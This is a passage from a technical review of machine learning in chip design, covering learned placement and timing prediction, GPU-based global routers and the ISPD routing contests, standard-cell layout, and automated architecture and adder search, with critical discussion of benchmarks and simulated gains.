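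In a harder test, Chen and Han trained the network on nine circuits and had it rank layouts of the tenth. The Kendall rank correlation with the true order was between 0.07 and 0.28, so the network put only 54–64% of pairs in the right order. On the five test circuits, the correlation averaged 0.58, or 79% of pairs. It is therefore hard to predict how well the method would work on an unfamiliar design.

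The optimiser can also exploit the network's errors. On one circuit, the true WNS improved for about 20 steps of the second stage and then got worse, as the layout became unlike any in the training data. PPAPlace keeps the layout with the best predicted timing, which limits the problem only while the predictions are roughly right.

Shi and colleagues tuned eight settings of Re2MaP on two small designs, running each trial through the entire flow, including detailed routing. After 50 trials, WNS improved by 45% and TNS by 57% on one design, but by 2% and 3% on the other. Each trial took about half an hour, so tuning one design took about a day. This method would be impractical for designs that need many hours per run.

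### How far to trust the benchmarks

The contest circuits from 2005 and 2015 are convenient because dozens of earlier papers report results on them. But full routing and timing analysis need detailed data about the manufacturing process and its cells, and older public circuit sets often can't complete the whole design flow. Many papers therefore stop at HPWL or an early routing pass on the contest circuits, and use a handful of OpenROAD designs for post-route results.

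A new method can also look better than it is when it is compared with old software. *See it to Place it* lists results for the eight 2015 circuits. MaskPlace had a lower whole-chip HPWL than DREAMPlace 4.0 on seven of them, but its HPWL was 1.5 to 2.4 times that of DREAMPlace 4.3.0 on all eight. The older figures come from a different paper, so some of the gap may be due to different settings.

Even the same placer on the same circuit can give very different results. Shi and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, two overlapping teams, both ran DREAMPlace 4.1.0 and MaskPlace through OpenROAD in a 45-nanometre process. They report the following post-route TNS in nanoseconds:

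| Circuit | DREAMPlace (Shi) | DREAMPlace (Xie) | MaskPlace (Shi) | MaskPlace (Xie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane-133 | −3,640 | −3,277 | −3,760 | −3,214 |
| Ariane-136 | −3,517 | −4,544 | −3,713 | −5,069 |
| BlackParrot | −129 | −32 | −142 | −668 |
| SweRV | −698 | −675 | −1,410 | −958 |

The two papers' results often differ by more than the 11–25% by which FlowPlace beat DREAMPlace. On Ariane-133, they disagree about which placer is better. They also disagree about MaskRegulate on Ariane-136, where its TNS was 3.4 times Hier-RTLMP's in ChiPBench but 3% better than Hier-RTLMP's in Shi and colleagues' test. Differences in training runs, tool versions and clock settings could all contribute.

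Most post-route comparisons run each method only once, so they can't show how much of the difference between methods is chance. *See it to Place it* is an exception, with three seeds for most entries. LaMPlace's TNS on Ariane-133 averaged −1,259 nanoseconds with a standard deviation of 767, so a single run could have made it look about as good as Hier-RTLMP, which scored −719, or nearly three times as bad. PPAPlace's results varied little across three seeds, but Chen and Han took several of the competing figures from other papers.

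Most of these circuits also use a 45-nanometre process, which is far behind those of current processors, so gains there may not carry over. In that process, Re2MaP's TNS on Ariane-133 was 11% better than that of TritonMP, an older OpenROAD placer. When Shi and colleagues repeated the test with the academic 7-nanometre process ASAP7, the difference was 1%. On SweRV, the other circuit they tested at 7 nanometres, every placer met the timing target. Both 7-nanometre designs were only 15–25% full, so they were probably too easy to show which placers were better. In a separate test, which included no learned placers, the team packed the 45-nanometre SweRV more tightly, until it was 80% full. Hier-RTLMP then failed to produce a layout, and TritonMP's layout had about 640,000 design-rule violations, compared with about 3,200 for Re2MaP's.

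## What can machine learning do for routing and timing?

Before any wires are drawn, trained networks can estimate where a chip's wiring will be congested and roughly how fast the chip will run. They are much less established at drawing the wires. In the large-chip routing contests of 2024 and 2025, the winning teams' published methods ran classical algorithms on GPUs and used no trained model. Machine learning has had clearer success on the smaller problem of wiring the inside of individual standard cells.

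### How a router connects a chip

A global router divides the chip into a grid of rectangles called G-cells. Neighbouring G-cells share an edge, whose capacity is the number of wires that can cross it. All wires on one metal layer run in the same direction, either horizontally or vertically, so a wire that turns a corner usually has to change layers through a small vertical connection called a via. The grids can be large. *GAP-LA* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists a version of the test circuit MemPool-Cluster with 12 million nets and ten layers of 3,719 × 3,719 G-cells.

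Overflow is the number of wires crossing an edge beyond its capacity. Suppose the shortest paths of two nets, A and B, both cross an edge with a capacity of one. If both nets use it, the overflow is 1. The router *DGR* applies a penalty of 500 per unit of overflow, 4 per via and 0.5 per unit of wire length. If A can avoid the edge with two more vias and two more units of wire, the detour adds a penalty of 2 × 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 9, far less than the 500 for the overflow. With two more vias, the detour would need 984 more units of wire to reach a penalty of 500.

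It also matters which net moves. If B's detour needs two vias and 20 units of wire, it costs 18, so A should be the one to go around. But most routers handle nets one after another. If A comes first, it takes the edge and B is left with the expensive detour. Routers therefore remove wires in congested places and route them again, a process called rip-up and reroute. A common scheme, PathFinder, raises the price of an edge for as long as too many nets use it. In the version that Murjani, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaRoute*, describe, the cost of an edge $e$ is

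$$\text{cost}(e) = W(e) + h(e) + p \cdot \text{overflow}(e).$$

$W$ is the basic cost, $p$ sets the penalty for current overflow, and $h$ is a history penalty that grows after each round by α times the overflow. With α = 4 and $p$ ignored, $h$ is 12 after three rounds in which both nets use the edge. That is more than the cost of A's detour but less than the cost of B's, so A takes its detour and B keeps using the edge.

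Global routing usually starts with a short tree of straight and L-shaped pieces for each net. The router assigns the pieces to metal layers, then rips up and reroutes the nets that cause overflow. Detailed routing follows, mostly within the corridors that global routing chose. It sets the exact tracks and redraws wires that conflict or break the factory's spacing rules. This step takes much longer than global routing.

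### Predicting congestion and rule violations

A congestion predictor takes a placement and returns a map of where the wires will be too dense. The placer can then spread out the cells there. It can also add the predicted congestion to its objective and follow the gradient, as PPAPlace does with timing.

Many predictors treat the placement as a stack of images. One standard image, the RUDY map, spreads each net's estimated wire evenly over the box around its pins. A net with a box 3 wide and 4 high has a half-perimeter wirelength of 7, so it adds 7/12 to each unit of area in the box. According to *Circuit as Set of Points* (2023), the congestion network Gpdl combines a RUDY map, a similar map for pins, and the outlines of the macros. RouteNet, a convolutional network from 2018, predicts violations of the factory's rules. In the same comparison, it also receives maps of cell density and congestion,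 so it needs a congestion estimate first.

*CircuitNet* (2022) is a public data set for training and comparing such networks. Its baseline for congestion had a normalised error of 0.040 and a structural similarity of 0.80, where 1 means that the predicted and true maps match. Given a random place with a rule violation and a random place without one, the baseline for violations assigned the first a higher risk 95% of the time. Roughly 63% of its warnings were correct, averaged over strict and lenient settings.

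The two numbers differ because violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 regions have violations, and the network flags 80 of them along with 0.5% of the clean regions. That is about 50 false alarms, so only 62% of the warnings are right. This is accurate enough to guide placement, since spreading out a few cells unnecessarily does little harm. An engineer who wants to know whether the chip can be manufactured still has to route it.

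Later work changed the network's input. *Circuit as Set of Points* drops the hand-made maps and treats the circuit's components as a cloud of points. ClusterNet, summarised in *Multimodal Chip Physical Design Engineer Assistant* (2025), groups the netlist into clusters and predicts which will cause congestion before placement starts. This is useful while an engineer can still change the circuit, but it can only find congestion caused by how the circuit is connected.

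GPUs have also made global routing fast enough to compete with congestion predictors. Xplace-R, presented at the 2024 International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD), builds a GPU router into the placer instead of a trained predictor. The best routers at that year's ISPD contest took between one and seven seconds to route Ariane. A predictor's speed still helps if the placer uses it in hundreds of iterations, but the placer can instead run a router occasionally, and a router doesn't need training data.

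### Predicting timing before routing

Exact slack values are only available after routing, so several groups have trained graph neural networks to predict them from a placement. The graph's nodes are the circuit's pins, and its edges are the wires and gates that connect them.

*PreRoutGNN for Timing Prediction with Order Preserving Partition* (2024) explains why predicting timing is harder than predicting congestion. A timing path can run through hundreds of components, and errors add up along the way. If a network misjudges each of 100 delays by one picosecond, the total is off by about 10 picoseconds when the errors are random, and by 100 when they all go the same way. Slack, the time a path has to spare, is also a small difference between large numbers. If a path has 60 picoseconds of slack in a 1,000-picosecond clock period, overestimating its delay by 7% makes it appear to fail.

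Another problem with ordinary graph networks is that a pin's summary still reflects only the nearest gates after a few rounds of updates. PreRoutGNN first trains a network on the whole circuit to give it a global view, then uses a second network with an update scheme built for long timing paths.

*E2ESlack* (Bodhe, Zhang and colleagues at Huawei, 2025) predicts when each signal arrives and separately estimates when it has to arrive; the difference is the slack. Earlier networks predicted only arrival times, which aren't enough to calculate worst negative slack (WNS) or total negative slack (TNS). *E2ESlack* estimated the required times better than both a learned predictor and a conventional timing tool working before routing. Its WNS and TNS were comparable to the values after routing and took up to 23 times less computing time.

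That speed-up looks less impressive compared with stopping after global routing. In Chen and Han's test, timing measured at that point ranked the placements dependably, and reaching it was about 18 times faster than completing detailed routing. The two speed-ups come from different circuits and tools, so they aren't directly comparable. But global routing needs no training, and a predictor that is only slightly faster has to be about as reliable to be worth using. A stronger reason to use timing predictors, given in PPAPlace, is that a placer can use them to work out which way to move each cell.

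### Why a predictor trained on one technology may fail on another

The RUDY map estimates the demand for wires but not the supply of routing tracks. If 20 wires need to cross an edge, they fit in a process that provides 24 tracks but overflow by 2 in one that provides 18. A network trained on a single process learns the supply indirectly, from which layouts were congested. Its predictions transfer poorly to a process with different wire spacing or a different number of layers, because the same placement has different congestion there. Predictions of rule violations transfer even less well, because the design rules also change.

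Timing has a similar problem, because a network trained at 45 nanometres would probably underestimate the delay of long wires on newer processes. In the open 45-nanometre library that most academic work uses, gates cause most of the delay, as Zhao and colleagues point out. A gate's output resistance can be more than 1,000 ohms, while the wire across one G-cell has less than 10, so wires there slow a signal mainly through their capacitance. But halving a wire's width and thickness quadruples its resistance per unit of length, so long wires cause more of the delay on newer processes.

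The training data also depends on the software that produced it. *Generalizable Cross-Graph Embedding for GNN-based Congestion Prediction* (2021) used data from two different pairs of placers and routers, and its main results counted congestion only on the lower half of the metal layers. With a different router or choice of layers, different places would count as congested.

Predictions can get much worse on unfamiliar circuits even within one manufacturing process, as PPAPlace's did, and presumably get worse still when the process changes too. The obvious remedy is to retrain on layouts from the new process, but most academic groups, unlike large chip companies, don't have many.

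### Routers that use learning or its tools

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Global Routing*, published in 2019, was by its own account the first attempt to apply deep reinforcement learning to global routing. Later work used the technique for track assignment, a part of detailed routing. Reinforcement learning is a natural candidate because routing is a sequence of decisions whose order matters, as the example with nets A and B shows.

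Simple rules for ordering nets already work well, though, so a learned ordering would have to beat them. Zhao and colleagues rank nets by how many failing paths run through them, and give the most critical ones first choice of the upper metal layers, where wires have much less resistance. Without this ordering, average total negative slack (TNS) on 12 circuits was 8% worse. Usually less than 1% of the nets mattered for timing. On one circuit with 768,239 nets, concentrating on nine of them removed every timing violation.

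*DGR* optimises all the nets at once. It lists a few candidate trees for each net and the possible L-shaped paths for each connection, and gives every candidate a probability. The expected wire length, vias and overflow are then smooth functions of the probabilities. Deep-learning software running on a GPU computes the gradients and shifts probability towards combinations that reduce these quantities.

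Nets A and B show a weakness of this method. If each net has a 50% probability of using the contested edge and picks its path at random, both will choose the edge 25% of the time, even though the expected demand is exactly 1 and so shows no overflow. DGR therefore adds random noise to the choices and gradually moves most probabilities close to 0 or 1. A classical program assigns the layers and repairs the remaining problems.

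On congested test circuits, DGR produced wires 0.95–4.08% shorter than the best academic routers did, with substantially less overflow. It can handle circuits with millions of nets. Like DREAMPlace, it uses machine-learning software but contains no trained model, and it starts each circuit from random probabilities. *DiffRouter* (2026) applies a similar idea to FPGAs, chips whose wiring customers can reconfigure after manufacture.

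### The ISPD routing contests

Nvidia researchers organised a global routing contest at ISPD in 2024 to encourage the use of GPUs and machine learning on circuits with up to 50 million cells. Liang, Agnesina and colleagues (2024), in *ISPD'24 Contest*, report that 18 teams submitted a final router. The score combined wire length, vias, overflow and running time, and larger circuits counted for more. Team Hippo from Peking University won, ahead of RL-Route from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and metaRoute, a team from Fudan University, Fuzhou University and a company. ISPD published the running times, in seconds:

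| Circuit | Hippo | RL-Route | metaRoute | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 6.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| MemPool-Group | 45 | 28 | 22 | 145 |
| MemPool-Cluster | 217 | 124 | 275 | 765 |
| Tera-Cluster | 1,940 | 1,352 | 1,862 | 7,717 |

MetaRoute had the best score on four of the seven circuits even though it used no GPU. Hippo won because it did best on the two largest circuits, which carried 61% of the weight.

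None of the three teams appears to have used a trained model. metaRoute presented classical steps, from simple initial paths to rip-up and reroute. Despite its name, RL-Route doesn't seem to use reinforcement learning. *InstantGR* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by members of the team, describes their router, which chooses paths with dynamic programming, a standard method that builds the best solution from the best solutions to smaller parts.

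InstantGR's speed comes largely from how it groups nets. A GPU can route many nets at once if they don't compete for the same edges. Earlier routers checked this by comparing the boxes around the nets, but two L-shaped routes can have overlapping boxes without touching. InstantGR compares the possible routes instead, which reduced the number of groups on the largest contest circuit from tens of thousands to hundreds. The current version is 2.16 times as fast as the 2024 winner and scores 1.6% better. *GANGR* (2025) trains a network to do this grouping, which is a fairly safe use of learning because a poor grouping mostly just slows the routing.

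The 2025 contest scored routers on timing, power and overflow instead, because the organisers had found the 2024 measures too crude to predict a chip's performance. Liang, Agnesina and colleagues (2025) report in *ISPD'25 Contest* that 12 teams submitted final routers. Hippo won again, RL-Route came second, and the top three all used a GPU. Hippo routed the hidden version of MemPool-Cluster in 414 seconds.

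Both leading teams have since published better routers, again without trained models. Hippo's two members helped develop GAP-LA, which improved average WNS by 9.9% and TNS by 4.5% over the contest winner, with 3.8% more congestion. About two thirds of the WNS gain came from a single circuit. *Gradient-Guided RC Weighting for Timing-Driven Global Routing* (Xiao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains over the same winner, 14.3% in WNS and 18.5% in TNS, with similar congestion.

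Xiao and Duan's team calculates how much each piece of wire affects the chip's timing. In the standard approximation, the delay of a piece is

$$R \left(\frac{C}{2} + C_{\text{down}}\right),$$

where $R$ and $C$ are its resistance and capacitance and $C_{\text{down}}$ is the capacitance of everything beyond it. Suppose a piece has a resistance of 100 ohms and a capacitance of 20 femtofarads. With another 40 femtofarads beyond it, its delay is 5 picoseconds. At the far end of the net, with nothing beyond it, the delay is 1 picosecond. Halving the resistance by moving to a higher layer saves 2.5 picoseconds in the first position and 0.5 in the second. The program works out such effects for every piece by passing gradients backwards through the circuit, the same technique that trains neural networks, and uses them as weights when it assigns layers.

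All these timing figures are estimates made after global routing on circuits in a 45-nanometre process, and they leave out the clock and power wiring. Chen and Han found that such estimates rank placements well, but they didn't compare different routers. Detailed routing could shrink some of the differences.

The AlphaRoute paper claims a far larger improvement using a language model. After each round, the model receives congestion statistics and suggests new values for the penalties in the PathFinder formula. The router applies the suggestions only after they have been checked against fixed rules. Murjani and colleagues report an overflow of 146,109 on the contest's Ariane circuit, 29.8 times lower than the best previous result.

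This comparison appears to mix two measures. Murjani and colleagues add up the excess wires on each edge. The contest scores each edge as a weight times $e^{0.5(d-c)}$, where $d$ is the number of wires and $c$ is the capacity, so an edge that is exactly full still adds its weight to the total. The contest winner's total on Ariane was 4,349,151 by the contest's measure, which is 29.8 times 146,109. The claimed 33-fold improvement in the overall score probably has the same cause, because overflow accounts for nearly all of the winner's score on this circuit.

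AlphaRoute also took roughly 43 minutes to run, about 136 times as long as the median contest entry, partly because its developers wrote it in Python. Switching to a different language model made no statistically significant difference to timing, and the developers conclude that the fixed rules and congestion statistics largely determine the outcome, so it is hard to tell whether the language model helped.

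### Laying out standard cells

Every standard cell needs its own small layout of transistors and wires. A chipmaker's library can have more than 1,000 cells, and they need new layouts for each manufacturing process. Each cell has few nets to route, but they have to fit in very little space under strict rules.

Nvidia's *NVCell* (2021) automates the layout of standard cells. A genetic algorithm draws the wires, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning then changes them step by step to remove rule violations. Learning suits this second step because the problems are small and similar, and a rule checker can show right away whether a change helped, whereas evaluating a macro placement may take hours.

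*NVCell 2* (Ho, Ho and colleagues, 2023) added a model that estimates whether a cell can be wired at all. On 94 cells that are particularly hard to route, the new version raised the number of layouts that passed all checks by 87.2%. It produced correct layouts for 98.9% of the cells in an industrial library of more than 1,000, but only 13.9% of the cells were smaller than the industrial versions, so its main benefit is probably the engineering time it saves.

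*Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024) uses a language model to suggest which transistors NVCell should group close together. The model adjusts the groups based on each resulting layout. In an industrial 2-nanometre process, this produced 23.5% more correct layouts for cells that store data than the previous best method, and reduced cell area by up to 19.4%.

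A smaller cell may not make the chip smaller by the same amount. The router still has to reach the cell's pins, and if the wiring above is crowded, the placer has to leave gaps between the cells. The results for NVCell and its successors cover single cells, so they don't show how much smaller or faster a finished chip would be.

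## Can automated search find better architectures and circuits?

Automated search finds better architectures in simulation. Google's FAST program designed AI chips with 2.4 to 3.7 times the performance per watt of a simulated version of its own TPU. Language models now reach good designs after tens or hundreds of simulations, where older methods needed thousands. But the researchers didn't build these chips, and the size of the gain depends heavily on the workload and the baseline. There is firmer evidence that search has produced smaller adders, though an adder is only a tiny part of a chip.

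### What the search has to choose

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built for one kind of calculation. For neural networks this is mostly matrix multiplication. Many accelerators do it in systolic arrays, grids of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The architect chooses the number and shape of the arrays, the size of the buffers (small on-chip memories) and how fast the chip can read its separate memory. The architect also chooses the number format, which brought much of the past gain in Nvidia's chips, and the dataflow, meaning which numbers stay in place in the array while others move through it.

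Design-space exploration is the automated search through these options. A program generates a design, a cost model estimates its speed, power and area, and the program uses these estimates to choose the next design.

Cost models range from short formulas to simulators that follow every tick of the clock. One of the simplest is the roofline model:

$$\text{speed} = \min(\text{peak speed},\ \text{memory bandwidth} \times \text{operations per byte read})$$

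TPU-v3, Google's third-generation chip, has a peak of 123 trillion operations per second and can read 900 billion bytes per second. EfficientNet-B7, an image-recognition network, does about 63 operations per byte on it. The formula therefore predicts about 57 trillion operations per second, or 46% of the peak. Google's engineers measured 14.8% on the real chip. The formula is off by a factor of three because it leaves out how badly the network's matrices fit the arrays.

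Simulating every possible design would take too long. Ten parameters with eight options each give 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, designs, which would take 34 years to simulate at one second each. Real design spaces are as large or larger, and a detailed simulation can take hours.

Many of the search methods are the same as in macro placement, including evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, but they optimise the cost model's score instead of the layout's. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries a design whose predicted score is promising or very uncertain. The search can also use predictions from a model trained on past designs instead of running the simulator.

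### FAST: searching hardware and software together

A chip's speed also depends on its software. The compiler decides how to spread each layer of a network over the arrays (the schedule). It also decides which intermediate results stay on the chip instead of making a round trip to the separate memory (fusion). Zhang, Huda and colleagues (2021), in *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators*, searched all of this at once. They worked at Google, and the team included Goldie and Mirhoseini of AlphaChip. Each trial of their program, FAST, has three steps:

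1. An optimiser proposes values for 16 hardware parameters, such as arrays with 1 to 256 multipliers per side.
2. A simulator looks for the best schedule for each layer on that hardware and estimates its time and power.
3. A mathematical solver decides which data to keep on the chip so that the total time is as short as possible.

FAST's hardware parameters alone allow about 10¹³ designs, and schedules and fusion choices raise this to as many as 10²³⁰⁰. Each search tries 5,000 of them, and one trial takes between ten minutes and two hours.

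EfficientNet shows where the gains come from. It relies on depthwise convolutions, a type of layer that saves arithmetic by handling each channel of an image separately. These make up 5% of EfficientNet-B7's operations but take 65% of its running time on TPU-v3, because a typical one can use only 9 of the 128 rows of an array. FAST found a design with the same number of multipliers in smaller arrays:

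| | TPU-v3 (simulated) | FAST-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic arrays | 4 of 128 × 128 | 64 of 32 × 32 |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 123 | 131 |
| Shared on-chip memory | 32 MB | 128 MB |
| Memory bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 448 GB/s |
| Share of peak speed used | 14% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B7 images per second | 210 | 733 |
| Performance per watt | 1 | 3.9 |

The parts of FAST-Large depend on each other. Its larger on-chip memory is useful only because fusion fills it. On this network, the design loses 37% of its performance per watt if it goes back to 128 × 128 arrays, and 55% without fusion.

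Separate designs for each network averaged 3.7 times the performance per watt of TPU-v3 across all the networks tested. For a group of five networks, a single shared design had 2.4 times the performance per watt of TPU-v3 and specialised designs had 2.8 times, so designing a chip for just one network added only about 17%.

Zhang and colleagues took some care to make the comparison fair. They scaled TPU-v3 to the same newer manufacturing process and simulated it too, so that a simulator that overestimated performance would do so for both sides. Their simulator came within about 8% of measurements on the real TPU-v3, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy on designs that look quite different.

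The comparison also favours FAST because TPU-v3 can train networks across thousands of chips, while FAST's designs only run trained ones, and because part of the gain comes from software. With FAST's schedules and fusion, an unchanged TPU-v3 ran 1.7 times as fast on average, compared with 3.8 times for FAST's own hardware. The 1.7 figure is optimistic, because some of those schedules might need changes to the chip.

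Zhang and colleagues also estimated that a company would need to install between 2,164 and 3,534 chips, depending on the network, to recover the cost of designing them with about 65 engineer-years of work. Savings depend more on the number of chips installed than on the size of the improvement. A chip with 1.5 times the performance per dollar saves a third of the old cost, and one with 100 times saves 99%, so replacing 8,000 old chips with the first kind saves more than replacing 2,000 with the second. This favours a design that serves several networks.

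### PRIME: learning from past designs

A new search normally starts its simulations from scratch. In *Data-Driven Offline Optimization For Architecting Hardware Accelerators*, Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2021) tried to reuse earlier simulations. Their method, PRIME, trains a network on stored results and then searches for the design with the lowest predicted latency (the time the accelerator takes to run a given neural network once). The design space had ten parameters and 452,760,000 combinations, many of them unusable because the compiler or the simulator fails on them.

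To keep the search from exploiting the network's errors, as happened with PPAPlace's timing predictor, the team trained the network $f$ to be pessimistic. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - y)^2\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x^-)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x')\right].$$

The first term makes the predictions match the known latencies $y$. The second raises the predicted latency of untested designs $x^-$ that an optimiser finds by exploiting the current network. The third does the same for designs $x'$ that are known to fail, which other methods usually discard.

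PRIME trained on at most 8,000 working designs per application, deliberately the worst ones from a random sample. The team then simulated its 256 most promising proposals and kept the best. The average latency was 1.54 times lower than with evolutionary search, the strongest competitor. The average hides a very uneven result. These are six of the nine applications, with latencies in milliseconds:

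| Application | PRIME | Evolutionary search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (images) | 207 | 239 | 1.15 |
| MobileNetV3 (images) | 454 | 501 | 1.10 |
| M5 (object detection) | 208 | 199 | 0.96 |
| M6 (object detection) | 131 | 120 | 0.92 |
| t-RNN decoder (speech) | 133 | 771 | 5.8 |
| t-RNN encoder (speech) | 131 | 865 | 6.6 |

Without the two speech networks, PRIME's average advantage shrinks to about 4%. Similarly, when one chip had to serve several applications, PRIME beat the best competitor by 1–8% on the three sets of applications without a speech network and by 32–41% on the four sets with one. PRIME was also 6% better than evolutionary search on two other types of accelerator.

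The speech results look more like a failure of the competing methods. On each speech network, three search methods found designs whose running times were within about a millisecond of each other. On the encoder, all three did worse than the best design in PRIME's training data, which took 585 milliseconds. Kumar and colleagues suspect that these methods got stuck early. Avoiding that is still an advantage for PRIME, since a designer doesn't know in advance where a search will get stuck, but better settings might have helped the other methods avoid it too.

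PRIME also cut simulation time by 93%. PRIME's total includes the time to run the trained network but not the simulations that produced the stored data, so the saving is largest for a company that already has such data or designs many chips. On applications PRIME had not been trained on, latency was on average 1.26 times lower than with evolutionary search, again mostly because of the speech networks.

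### How much does the search algorithm matter?

Automated search improves designs less than papers introducing a new algorithm suggest. Krishnan, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) connected five search methods to the same simulators in *ArchGym*: reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimisation, a genetic algorithm, ant-colony optimisation and random search. They ran 21,600 experiments with about 1.5 billion simulations on four problems, including a memory controller and a neural-network accelerator.

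Each method found a design as good as the best with at least one choice of settings, but could do far worse with others. On the memory controller, the middle half of the results across settings had a spread of up to 90%. Krishnan and colleagues call this the "hyperparameter lottery", since a method can win a comparison merely because its developers happened to tune it well and its rivals badly.

Researchers compared GAMMA, a genetic algorithm with special operations for spreading neural networks over an accelerator, with an ordinary genetic algorithm. The ordinary one found better solutions after about 4,000 tuning experiments, which took two days. AlphaChip's critics also objected to its baseline, and they improved the annealer that AlphaChip had beaten.

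The number of simulations matters more. With up to 10,000 simulations, random search performed about as well as most of the other methods, and reinforcement learning did poorly. With 100,000, reinforcement learning did much better, but the simpler methods remained competitive. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that slow cost models are the bottleneck. They trained a model that replaces the memory simulator and runs 2,000 times faster. It was much more accurate when trained on data from several search methods than on the same amount of data from one, because each method explores different parts of the design space.

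In the FAST study, Zhang and colleagues found that a swarm-based optimiser beat Bayesian and random search on EfficientNet-B7 after 2,000 trials. But most of FAST's gain came from letting the program change features such as array sizes and fusion, and a well-tuned version of another search method might have found similar designs.

### Language models as the search method

A human architect can work out from each simulation what to change, and so doesn't need thousands of them. For example, if the memory can't keep up, the architect knows that adding multipliers won't help. Since 2025, researchers have tried to get language models to reason in the same way.

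Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, applied this to GPUs. Their design space has eight parameters and 4.7 million combinations, and their simulator needs about six hours of processor time per design, so simulating all of them would take about 3,200 processor-years. Their system, LUMINA, works in stages:

1. A language model reads the simulator's source code and lists which parameters affect which results. For example, the number of cores affects the peak speed of vector arithmetic.
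2. The system changes each parameter slightly and records the effect.
3. It simulates a design and finds the main bottleneck, such as the links between chips.
4. The model proposes a change that relieves the bottleneck and saves area elsewhere.
5. The system uses the result to correct its rules, then repeats the last three stages.

In 20 tries, LUMINA found six designs that are smaller than Nvidia's A100 and perform better when running GPT-3, a language model from 2020. No other method in the test found any in the same number of tries. The improved designs have fewer cores but more tensor units and memory bandwidth. One of them takes 41% less time to produce the first word fragment of a reply and 5% less for each later one.

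The 5% is smaller than the simulator's error, which can reach 10%, although some of that error probably cancels when both chips go through the same simulator. The A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia has since put more silicon into tensor arithmetic. LUMINA quickly rediscovered a good direction, but it didn't show that it could improve on a current chip.

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft also gave open language models 465 multiple-choice questions on finding bottlenecks, predicting performance and choosing parameters. The best model's accuracy varied a lot between the three tasks, so LUMINA adds its own checks.

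*AgentDSE* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler setup, in which a general-purpose coding agent gets a folder with a task description, the allowed parameter values, a script that runs the simulator, and a file for notes. The agent writes a design, runs the script, records what it learned and tries again.

The main comparison was with DOSA, which trains a predictor on 72,701 simulations and then improves designs by following its gradient. Both methods designed hardware for ResNet-50, an image network, and each design's score was its energy multiplied by its running time, so lower was better. When both methods designed hardware for each of 24 layers separately, the agent scored better on nine layers, tied on 13 and scored worse on two. On one of those two, DOSA's score was less than half the agent's. When a single design served all 24 layers, DOSA's score was 1.15 times the agent's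 average over three runs. The agent used about 444 simulations per run and $12 of model access.

Wang and colleagues count 72,869 simulations for DOSA, about 165 times the agent's 444. Nearly all of them generated training data, and the search itself took only 168. The total is the fair figure to compare for a new type of accelerator, because DOSA would need new data, but the 168 is the fair one for repeated searches on the same type.

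All three runs of the agent chose the largest array the rules allowed. The score doesn't include area, so it doesn't directly penalize a larger array, but a company would have to pay for the extra silicon.

Language models can also write new designs instead of choosing values for a fixed list of parameters. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. *ArchAgent* (2026) applies it to a processor's cache replacement policy, the rule that decides which data to discard when the cache is full. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule's code inside a processor simulator and scored each version mainly by instructions per clock cycle. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) reports that a search of up to a month produced rules that beat the best earlier ones by 0.9% on a heavily studied set of single-core programs and by 5.3% on recordings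 of Google's multicore workloads. The small gain on the single-core programs suggests that human designers had left little room for improvement there.

Other groups are extending the approach to more kinds of chips. *Beacon* (2026) uses several cooperating language models to design accelerators that combine different chiplets (small chips in one package). *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026) aims to cut the number of simulations needed to design neural processing units.

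### What a simulated gain is worth

A search picks the design with the best estimate, so it favors designs whose estimates are too good. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and the cost model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5%. The design with the best estimate will look about 16% better than it is, or about 9% better if there are only 20 designs. Methods that need fewer simulations therefore have less of this bias. But a language model that has read the simulator's code, as in LUMINA, may learn the simulator's quirks along with the principles of good design.

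The AgentDSE paper found that the agent's notes make quirks in the simulator easier to spot. The notes record why the agent tried each design, so an engineer can see when an apparent gain comes from one of those quirks. A conventional optimiser returns only parameters and scores.

Errors of this size are too small to account for a twofold or threefold gain like FAST's, but gains of 5–15% are much less certain. All of these estimates come from before layout, since the designs from FAST, PRIME, LUMINA and AgentDSE did not go through placement and routing, let alone manufacturing. FAST-Large, for example, has four times as much on-chip memory as TPU-v3, so its energy use would depend heavily on the layout, and it would gain less from recent processes, which barely shrank SRAM.

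### Smaller adders from reinforcement learning

Programs can also search below the level of architecture for better arithmetic circuits. Adders are a natural target because they appear throughout a chip and their structure is simple to describe.

To add two binary numbers, a circuit has to compute the carry into each position, which depends on all the lower positions. It can do this by combining values in order with an operation written ∘. With four positions, the simplest circuit computes $x_1 \circ x_0$, then combines the result with $x_2$, then with $x_3$, which takes three operations in three steps. A faster circuit computes $x_3 \circ x_2$ at the same time as $x_1 \circ x_0$ and then joins the two, so the last carry is ready after two steps. It needs four operations in total, because position 2 still needs its own result. Designers call such circuits prefix adders. A 32-bit one has 465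 places where an extra operation can be included or left out, which allows up to 2⁴⁶⁵ (about 10¹⁴⁰) arrangements.

In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained a network at Nvidia to search these arrangements. The network starts from a standard adder and adds or deletes one operation at a time. After each change, a simple procedure adds any missing operations that the others need, so every circuit the network visits adds correctly. Open-source synthesis software then builds the adder from logic gates in a 45-nanometre process and measures its area and delay. The network is rewarded for improving these measurements over the previous version.

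This measurement takes about 36 seconds for a 64-bit adder, and training needed 500,000 steps, so the team ran 192 synthesis processes in parallel. They finished in about five days.

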